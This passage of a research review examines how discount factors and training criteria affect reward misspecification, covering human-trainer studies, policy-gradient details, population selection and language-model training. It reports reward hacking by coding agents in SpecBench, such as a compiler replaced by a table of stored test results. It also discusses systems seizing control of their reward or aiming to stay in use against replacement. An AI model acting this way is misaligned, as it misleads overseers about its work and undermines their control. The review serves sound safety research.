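The trainers did adapt. Every trainer at γ = 0 gave mostly praise, but most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly punishment. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water received the highest ratios of praise to punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

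Adapting was seldom enough to remove the circuits. Knox and Stone found at least one in 35 of the 42 reward models, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. An agent that maximised the undiscounted total under any of these 35 models would never finish. (An earlier paper, Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, put the share with a circuit at 66.7 per cent. In the full article, that figure is the share of trainers who gave mostly praise.)

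A trainer could avoid positive circuits by never giving praise, but the agent would then hurry towards any ending, good or bad. In a later version of the grid, where a pit is closer to the start than the water is, constant punishment would tend to drive the agent into the pit.

### The same grid without an ending

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid study with one change, a reset like the one Dewanto and Gallagher later proposed. When the agent reached the water, it went back to the start and later rewards still counted, so general praise no longer discouraged finishing.

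With 107 trainers, agents with a high γ no longer did worse, as long as γ was below 1. Agents at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the differences between the four discount factors below 1 were not significant. Agents at γ = 1, which does not suit endless tasks, did worse. Trainers also no longer had to be harsh to succeed at high γ.

The two studies took place at different times with different people, so the comparison between them is not randomised. But the pit experiment did randomly assign people to its two versions, both with γ = 0.99. Agents that returned to the start were much more likely to reach the water at least ten times than those whose episodes ended there (p < 0.0001). The groups had only 15 and 16 trainers, but the effect was large.

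Knox and Stone also tested what successful agents from the endless version had learned:

- **Starting off the route.** They placed each agent in ten squares away from the best path. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often.
- **Blocking the route.** They put an obstacle two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

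The far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was, while the others had learned a list of moves. The first test is not fully conclusive, because agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in the ten squares. Still, these results are evidence against short horizons even when the reward comes from people who praise too much, because an agent with γ = 0 needs someone to tell it what to do in every new situation.

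### Learners that update nearby states

The near-optimal agent was possible only because the grid had just 30 squares. In larger tasks, an agent can't keep recalculating the value of every state, so most algorithms concentrate on states near the current one. Knox and Stone tried such an agent, which planned by simulating sequences of up to 40 moves from its current square.

It did much worse in the endless grid at γ = 0.99. It took a median of 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the near-optimal agent. Knox and Stone suspect that it stayed near the squares it had updated most often, much as Q-learning got stuck in a corner of Schneckenreither's grid.

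In the endless version of mountain car, returning the car to the start improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. However, performance still fell steadily above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. Knox and Stone attribute this to the learning algorithm, which also updated mainly nearby states. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody calculated the best policy under those 19 proxies. Some of them may give more reward per step for looping than for finishing, in which case a better algorithm would not help.

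In the grid with the pit, the weaker learner outperformed the near-optimal one when episodes ended at the water (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect the weaker learner was less likely to find the positive circuits. An experiment with a weak learner can therefore make a dangerous criterion look safer than it is.

### How long it takes to return to the goal

The argument that average reward is fragile can still hold despite the success in the endless grid. A far-sighted agent loiters in the three-state task of Marklund and colleagues, which is also endless. The main difference is how long the agent takes to return to the goal. A full round took 19 moves in the grid, while a return takes 102 steps on average in the three-state task, far above the 21-step limit for avoiding the trap.

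An invented example with the grid's dimensions separates the two effects. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal 19 steps from the start and nothing along the way, but wrongly gives 0.2 per step for circling near the start.

| After reaching the goal | Goal, γ = 0.99 | Circling, γ = 0.99 | Goal, average | Circling, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 8.3 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
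| The agent restarts at once | 48 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| The agent restarts after 100 empty steps | 12 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Restarting makes the goal the better choice under both criteria unless the wait is long. The average-reward agent heads for the goal as long as a round takes fewer than 50 steps. For the agent with γ = 0.99, the limit is about 54 steps, so the two are almost equally fragile here. An agent with γ = 0.9 circles in all three cases because the goal is too far away to outweigh an immediate reward of 0.2.

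Real trainers also praised the robot on its way to the water. This probably helped, because a robot that goes in circles must sometimes move away from the water. If the trainer praises progress more than retreat, a full round earns more per step than a circuit. A restart therefore protects against a trainer who is generous everywhere, but not against one who is especially generous at one spot the agent can keep visiting.

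### Thousands of reward functions

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) compares many more proxies. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Each proxy assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

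Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such proxies at each discount factor and ranked the proxies by the true reward the agents collected over 2,000 episodes. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
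| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Two learning rates | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, a proxy that beats another at γ = 0.99 also beats it at γ = 0.8 only about 54 per cent of the time. A designer who tested a reward function at one discount factor would learn almost nothing about how well it works at another.

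The correlations in the table mix the effect of the criterion with the speed of learning, so they can't by themselves show that the criterion decides which reward errors do harm. The last row shows the effect of changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The learning rate has no effect on which policy is best, yet changing it altered the ranking of the proxies about as much as changing γ did. This is because the scores include everything that happened during training, so a proxy that the agent learns slowly ranks low even if its best policy is perfect.

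The extreme cases also show that neither a long nor a short horizon was safer for every proxy. One proxy gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it collected about 94,000 in true reward at γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. Agents trained on another proxy collected about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.5.

### Thirty experts

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to solve the same task in an hour. The participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, including γ.

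Sixteen of the 30 experts (53 per cent) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Even a perfect learner with the expert's own γ would have done the wrong thing under these functions. The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had tried but not submitted a function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

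The interviews suggest why so many reward functions failed. Most of the experts (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, on the reasonable view that this is better than being both. This created a positive circuit, and the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

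Another submission shows the effect of return time. Its reward function gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for meeting either need alone and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. It worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones, where the agent stayed at the water. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes to the food whenever it isn't thirsty and to the water whenever it is earns about 0.62 of proxy reward per step when the two are three steps apart. When they are nine steps apart, it often becomes thirsty before it can eat, and earns about 0.38. Staying at the water earns a little under 0.5 in both layouts, so with the same reward function and the same criterion, the error does harm only when the trip is long.

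### Newer comparisons

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares the two extremes of γ with a fixed proxy, a function learned from simulated preferences between short clips. One agent (γ = 0) always took the action with the highest immediate value of this function. The other (γ = 1) treated the function as a reward and maximised the undiscounted total. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, the two agents performed differently only 75 times. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or a negative total.

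If the best loop has a positive total reward, the undiscounted agent never ends the episode. It therefore fails when the task is to reach an exit, but does well when the exit is a trap. If that total is negative, the agent heads for any exit. The myopic agent has neither bias. Knox and colleagues reduced the bias by adding clips that continued past the end of an episode, so the program could learn how rewards during the task compare with the zero reward that follows it. They warn that some bias often remains.

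Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the discount factor γ across randomly generated tasks. They optimised a proxy reward more and more strongly and measured how far the true score fell from its peak, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The fall was slightly larger at higher γ. The fitted line rises from about 0.003 near γ = 0 to 0.010 near γ = 1, with a correlation of 0.07. The distance between the proxy and the true reward correlated more strongly with the fall, at 0.29.

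Karwowski and colleagues ran the broadest sweep of γ so far. Their results support the claim that short horizons reduce the damage from a wrong reward, but provide little evidence about the long horizons at the centre of the dispute. They drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one task in a hundred had an effective horizon above 100 steps. They also discounted the true reward at the agent's own γ, so late harms hardly counted against a short-sighted agent. The reward errors were random, and random errors seldom resemble mistakes such as rewarding an agent for loitering near a goal.

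A shorter horizon can also help when the proxy is wrong because there was too little data to learn it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied inverse reinforcement learning from a limited number of expert demonstrations. They proved a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the expert's. If H is the effective horizon that the program uses, H₀ the expert's own (with H no longer than H₀) and R the largest possible reward, the limit can be written as

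2·R·c·H² + R·(H₀ − H).

The first part comes from errors in the inferred reward. The factor c shrinks roughly as 1/√N as the number of demonstrations N grows. The second part is the loss from planning over too short a time. If c did not depend on H, the limit would be lowest at H = 1/(4c), so four times as many demonstrations would double that horizon. But c also rises slowly with H, because a longer horizon allows more policies that could fit the data by accident.

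Xu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, in which a wrong discount factor can ruin the inferred reward. Those theorems concern how well a reward holds up when someone uses it with a different γ, whereas Xu and colleagues infer the reward and plan with it at the same γ, and judge only the resulting policy. Their result also doesn't test a fixed proxy, because they infer a separate reward function for each horizon.

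### Adding up rewards in language models

When developers fine-tuned early chatbots such as ChatGPT on human preferences, they optimised each reply as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ = 0 across a conversation, and that the developers gave no reason for it. How rewards add up within a reply can also matter.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems with a process reward model, a program that scores each step of the written solution. They compared two ways of combining the scores. The usual way is to value each step by the sum of its own score and all later scores. Training with this sum collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write high-scoring opening remarks about how to approach the problem, but never solved it.

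The alternative to summing the scores of a solution's steps was to value the solution by its worst step. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on whether the final answer was correct, and needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps. An extra step that scores well can raise the sum but not the minimum, so the models gained nothing by adding extra steps.

The result shows that whether a faulty reward model is usable can depend on how its rewards are combined. It does not show that a shorter horizon is better, because the minimum is taken over the whole solution. Using the minimum can also cause problems, since one correct step with a mistakenly low score can give a good solution a low score overall, and a model can reduce its risk of a low score by writing fewer steps. The exploits that Cheng and colleagues list include solutions with one step or none.

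*SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents on programs of different sizes. The largest gap between apparent and real success was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Larger programs offer more places to cheat. The study varied the size of the task and not the optimality criterion, so its results are evidence about long tasks rather than long horizons. They don't show whether agents with another discount factor would have cheated less.

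### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies trained an agent to maximise average reward. The endless grid at γ = 0.99 came closest, with an effective horizon of about five rounds. Most of the tasks were tiny, and Knox and Stone's algorithms are more than a decade old. The comparisons also tended to change something besides the criterion, such as the trainer's behaviour, the speed of learning or the measure of harm.

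A better experiment would begin with tasks small enough to solve exactly. The researchers would write down a true reward and a set of proxies, each with one error of known size. The errors would vary in whether they recur or happen once, and in whether they overstate or understate the true reward. For each proxy, the researchers would calculate the best policy under several discount factors, total reward over a fixed number of steps, average reward and Blackwell optimality. They would also vary the number of steps it takes to return to the goal, from one to perhaps a thousand. They would score every policy on the same measure, such as its true reward over 10,000 steps, including any one-time harm.

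If the calculations so far are right, average reward will do worst on recurring errors that give too much reward, provided the goal takes a long time to reach again. If the agent can get back to the goal quickly, average reward will do about as well as γ = 0.99 on these errors. It will do better than short-horizon criteria on one-off errors that lead to lasting harm.

A second stage would use rewards from people. Each trainer would teach an agent with a randomly chosen discount factor, and the researchers would then freeze the resulting reward model and optimise it under every criterion. This would separate the effect of the criterion from the way trainers adapt to it, which Knox and Stone could only do in part. It would also show how often people make each kind of error, which designers need to know to choose a criterion, even if they already know which errors each criterion fails on.

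## Whether a trained system follows its training criterion

The calculations so far give the best policy under each criterion, but training may produce a different one. This matters most to a designer who shortens the horizon for safety, because the protection depends on the trained system having that horizon.

### A discount term that most code leaves out

Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method. The program runs the current policy, then adjusts its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. To maximise the discounted sum from the start of an episode, the program should weight the adjustment for the action at step t by

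γᵗ · (discounted sum of the rewards from step t onwards).

Discounting enters this formula twice. The sum in brackets gives less weight to rewards that come long after the action, and the factor γᵗ gives less weight to actions that come late in the episode. At γ = 0.99, the action at step 500 has less than 1 per cent of the first action's weight, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of a long episode.

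*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the factor γᵗ, and only one of the original papers mentions it. Without the factor, the program evaluates each action by the rewards over about the next 1/(1−γ) steps and gives actions at all time steps equal weight. This matches neither the discounted sum nor the undiscounted total.

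Nota and Thomas proved that, for every γ below 1, there is a task in which this update is not the gradient of any score. In their example, the agent earns 1 only if it makes the right choice twice in a row. The update multiplies the incentive to improve the first choice by γ, but not the incentive to improve the second. If the update were the gradient of a score, the second choice would affect the update to the first exactly as much as the first affects the update to the second, but here the two effects differ by a factor of γ.

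Another of their examples ends in the worst possible policy. An agent has to use the same odds of choosing A or B in every state, and γ is 0. Its rewards are:

| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 | −1 |
| Second step | −2 | 2 |
| Third step | 100 | −100 |
| Total | 99 | −99 |

A has the higher first reward, which is all that the discounted sum counts at γ = 0, and also the higher total. But the update compares immediate rewards at every step. A has an advantage of 2 at the first step and B has an advantage of 4 at the second, so the update pushes the agent towards B. The third reward has no influence because it depends on the second choice.

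MONA, the myopic training method described earlier, uses an update of this form. It trains every action on its own reward and approval, whereas a literal discounted sum with γ = 0 would train only the first action of each episode. In this example, an overseer who foresaw the third reward could correct the result by approving of A at the second step.

The practical importance of the missing factor is uncertain. Neural networks commonly share one policy between states, and Nota and Thomas expect similar failures in long tasks at γ = 0.99. They also acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total, which is often closer to what engineers want. At γ = 1 the missing factor equals 1, so the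 problem disappears.

### Selection across episodes

Even if every update is myopic, a second process that chooses between trained agents can favour far-sighted ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is therefore the better policy for any discount factor γ above 0.5, but an agent with γ = 0 should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up current reward for future reward despite its myopic training.

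Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method with γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward function and the discount factor had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues identified two causes of the cooperation. Selection after several steps can favour an agent whose earlier cooperation has raised its current reward. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, which a longer time scale can't explain. The likely cause in that case is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection happens.

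The same correlation can mislead a myopic agent even without selection. In three of five runs of Q-learning with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had mostly tried defecting after it had just defected, and cooperating after it had just cooperated, so it underestimated the value of defecting.

Moving each agent to a different copy of the game at every step reduced cooperation to near the original level in most settings, because another agent then received the benefit of cooperating. But with ten agents and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

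The researchers also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click on. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts than others with the same accuracy. Moving the recommenders between copies of the environment did not work well here.

These are tiny models under unusually strong selection, which copies parameters directly from one agent to another. A company applies a weaker form of the same pressure when it tries several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best results after six months. This comparison may favour a version that raised its later scores by changing its users, even if that version was trained with γ = 0.

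### Aims narrower or wider than the episode

A system can also learn an aim that agrees with the training criterion during training but differs from it later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a system that seeks reward on the whole episode from one that seeks only the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

Here an episode is a set of actions that share a reward, so it may not correspond to one conversation. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the check is a separate episode. If they give one reward for the combined results of several conversations, those conversations form a single episode.

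When a single reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so the two aims lead to the same behaviour and training cannot favour either. They could lead to different behaviour if the system had a chance to seize control of its reward. Doing so would normally take many actions, so a system that cares only about the current action has less reason to start. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the system might cooperate across its actions. Once one action gained control of the reward, the system could easily use it to reward the earlier ones.

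MONA makes the narrower aim more likely but does not guarantee it, since training might produce a mixture of habits. A system might also learn too wide an aim. If it was trained on short tasks, it might treat its whole deployment as one episode, which would give it time for plans that were impossible in training.

Some systems might instead aim to remain in use, even if that means less reward. Redwood Research suggests testing for reward-seeking by truthfully offering a system full control of its own training in an isolated container. A system that seeks reward on the episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum. A system that aims to stay in use would refuse, because it would expect developers to replace it if it accepted. Removing every system that fails the test could therefore leave the systems with the longer horizon, through the same kind of selection as in the prisoner's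 dilemma experiment.

Redwood Research presents these as idealised cases and expects real systems to have mixed motives. The argument still shows that knowing a system's discount factor and episode length is not enough to predict how far ahead it will plan in a new setting.

### Steps and episodes in language-model training

For language models, the horizon depends on what counts as a step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the state is the prompt plus the text written so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The episode ends when the model finishes its reply or reaches a length limit.

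| Kind of training | Step | Episode | Usual reward | Usual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | A token or the whole reply | One reply | One score from a reward model | None (γ = 1) |
| Reasoning | A token or the whole solution | One solution, including the reasoning | One check of the final answer | None (γ = 1) |
| Agents that act over several turns | A token or a turn, such as a tool call | The run, up to a limit on turns | Often one score at the end | Usually none, with some experiments below 1 |

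Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) reports that virtually all programs for preference training use γ = 1. The reward model scores the whole reply, so there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit. This γ applies to the tokens within a reply, so the report is compatible with Knox and colleagues' point that chatbot training used γ = 0 across a conversation.

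*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual setup for reasoning models, which it takes from the DeepSeek-R1 paper, also reduces to a one-step problem. The model receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a reward, and no later situation follows. This fits agents less well, because their tool calls change what they encounter next. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for such agents.

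Even with γ = 1, details of the code can change the incentives. Some programs average the training signal over the tokens of each reply before combining replies. In Lambert's example, each token then gets a weight of 0.25 in a four-token reply and 0.14 in a seven-token one, so a long bad reply is corrected less per token than a short one. Some versions of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, use a second decay factor, λ, often set to 0.95, which gives less weight to later surprises in the reward and relies on a learned forecast instead. A surprise 100 tokens ahead keeps about 0.6 per cent of its weight, so a poor forecast could shorten the horizon in practice.

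Training now also includes stages that don't directly maximise a task reward. According to Lambert's account of the developers' technical reports, Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to document a recipe in which developers train specialist models, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to match them on text that the single model writes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten specialists. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before this step. The final model may inherit a specialist's reward hacking without receiving the faulty reward. Lambert also says that the developers of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training process, so outsiders can't confirm which criterion they use.

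### One reward at the end

Most of the reward errors discussed so far did damage by recurring. A language model that gets only one score per episode can't collect a false reward repeatedly, as the boat in the lagoon does, so the error counts once however long the episode lasts. Rewarding individual steps of a solution lets errors recur again. In the mathematics experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on the sum of step scores collapsed. In one example, the sum had made opening remarks more likely and incorrect attempts at a solution less likely. Scoring by the worst step instead made every step in that example less likely, most of all the first incorrect one.

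A system trained with a single final reward can still learn multi-step hacks, because with γ = 1 every action in a successful run gets full credit, including an action that only disabled a check.

Lowering γ would not make such an agent usefully myopic. Yang and colleagues point out that discounting a final reward favours shorter outputs, because a reward at step T has a weight of γ^(T−1). This could encourage reward hacking if cheating is faster than doing the work. In a hypothetical case, a coding agent can pass 97 per cent of its tests after five turns by storing the expected answers, or all of them after 50 turns by writing a real program.

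| Discount factor per turn | Stored answers | Real program | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | real program |
| 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.952 | stored answers |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.61 | stored answers |

The real program scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9993. Here the shorter horizon does more harm, although the reward error favours the agent and would count only once. At γ = 0, turns before the last would get no credit, so the agent would need other guidance, such as an overseer's approval.

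### Larger programs and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (May 2026) tests coding agents for reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program repeatedly. The visible tests check features one at a time, while a hidden set checks whether the same features work together, as the specification requires. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

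Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gaps were on the biggest programs, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The worst example was a C compiler that looked up stored results instead of compiling. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the table because it selected versions by their visible scores. Selection can therefore favour a hack after the model's training is over.

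Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate parts that did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not handle columns from joined tables. This failure may reflect a lack of skill more than an exploit. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

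The growth with program size is still evidence about long tasks, not long training horizons, because the researchers did not train any models. They gave already trained models larger tasks, which have more connections between parts and more behaviour that the visible tests miss.

In older experiments, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, smaller models let a car merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed but also the average journey time.

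In *SpecBench*, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues trained each agent directly on the faulty reward, so a better learner came closer to the policy that was optimal under the criterion. *SpecBench* tests whether a finished model can build what the specification describes, and general skill helps with that. An experiment on discounting has to separate both effects from the effect of the horizon.

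### What has been varied in language models

A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that varied the discount factor in language-model agents on long tasks and measured reward hacking. The closest evidence on credit assignment comes from the two-step tasks used to test MONA.

Several studies vary the discount factor γ for other reasons. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints that the answer was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to fewer guesses, close to the roughly 5.6 that repeated halving needs. The study also notes that discounting does not fit GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Engineers who use GRPO adjust the limit on turns instead. The excerpted results cover speed and success in a game with a correct reward, so they cannot show how discounting changes the effects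 of a faulty reward.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that lower discount factors shortened solutions to mathematics problems but could reduce accuracy. In its main comparisons, discounting appears to cause almost no loss of accuracy, partly because the researchers reported only settings whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted run. They measured correctness and length, so a model that reached right answers by an illegitimate shortcut would have counted as a success.

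*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that, with enough training, models learned to exploit a reward for length, and that a penalty for repetition reduced this. The researchers gave each kind of reward its own discount factor. The repetition penalty worked better with a low discount factor, which concentrated the penalty on the repeated words, while the reward for correct answers worked better with a high one. When they lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model abandoned promising approaches too quickly. The best discount factor may therefore differ between parts of the same reward, but the study covered only single solutions and did not compare how often a fixed faulty reward led to hacking at different discount factors.

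A direct experiment could use coding tasks with visible and hidden tests. Researchers would train copies of one model with different per-turn discount factors, including 0 and 1, and keep the tasks, turn limits and amount of training the same. The reward should arrive during the task, because discounting a single final reward mainly encourages speed. For example, the agent could gain a point for each visible test that starts to pass and lose one for each that stops passing. Without discounting, these points add up to the change in the number of visible tests passed from start to finish.

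The researchers would also plant exploits that need two, ten or fifty turns of preparation. If short horizons protect against multi-step hacks, copies with a low γ should use fewer of the long exploits. The researchers should compare copies with similar visible scores, so that an agent does not appear safe merely because it has learned little. They could then repeat the training with selection between copies. Testing the resulting agents on tasks several times longer than any in training would show whether they still plan only as far ahead as their discount factor implies.
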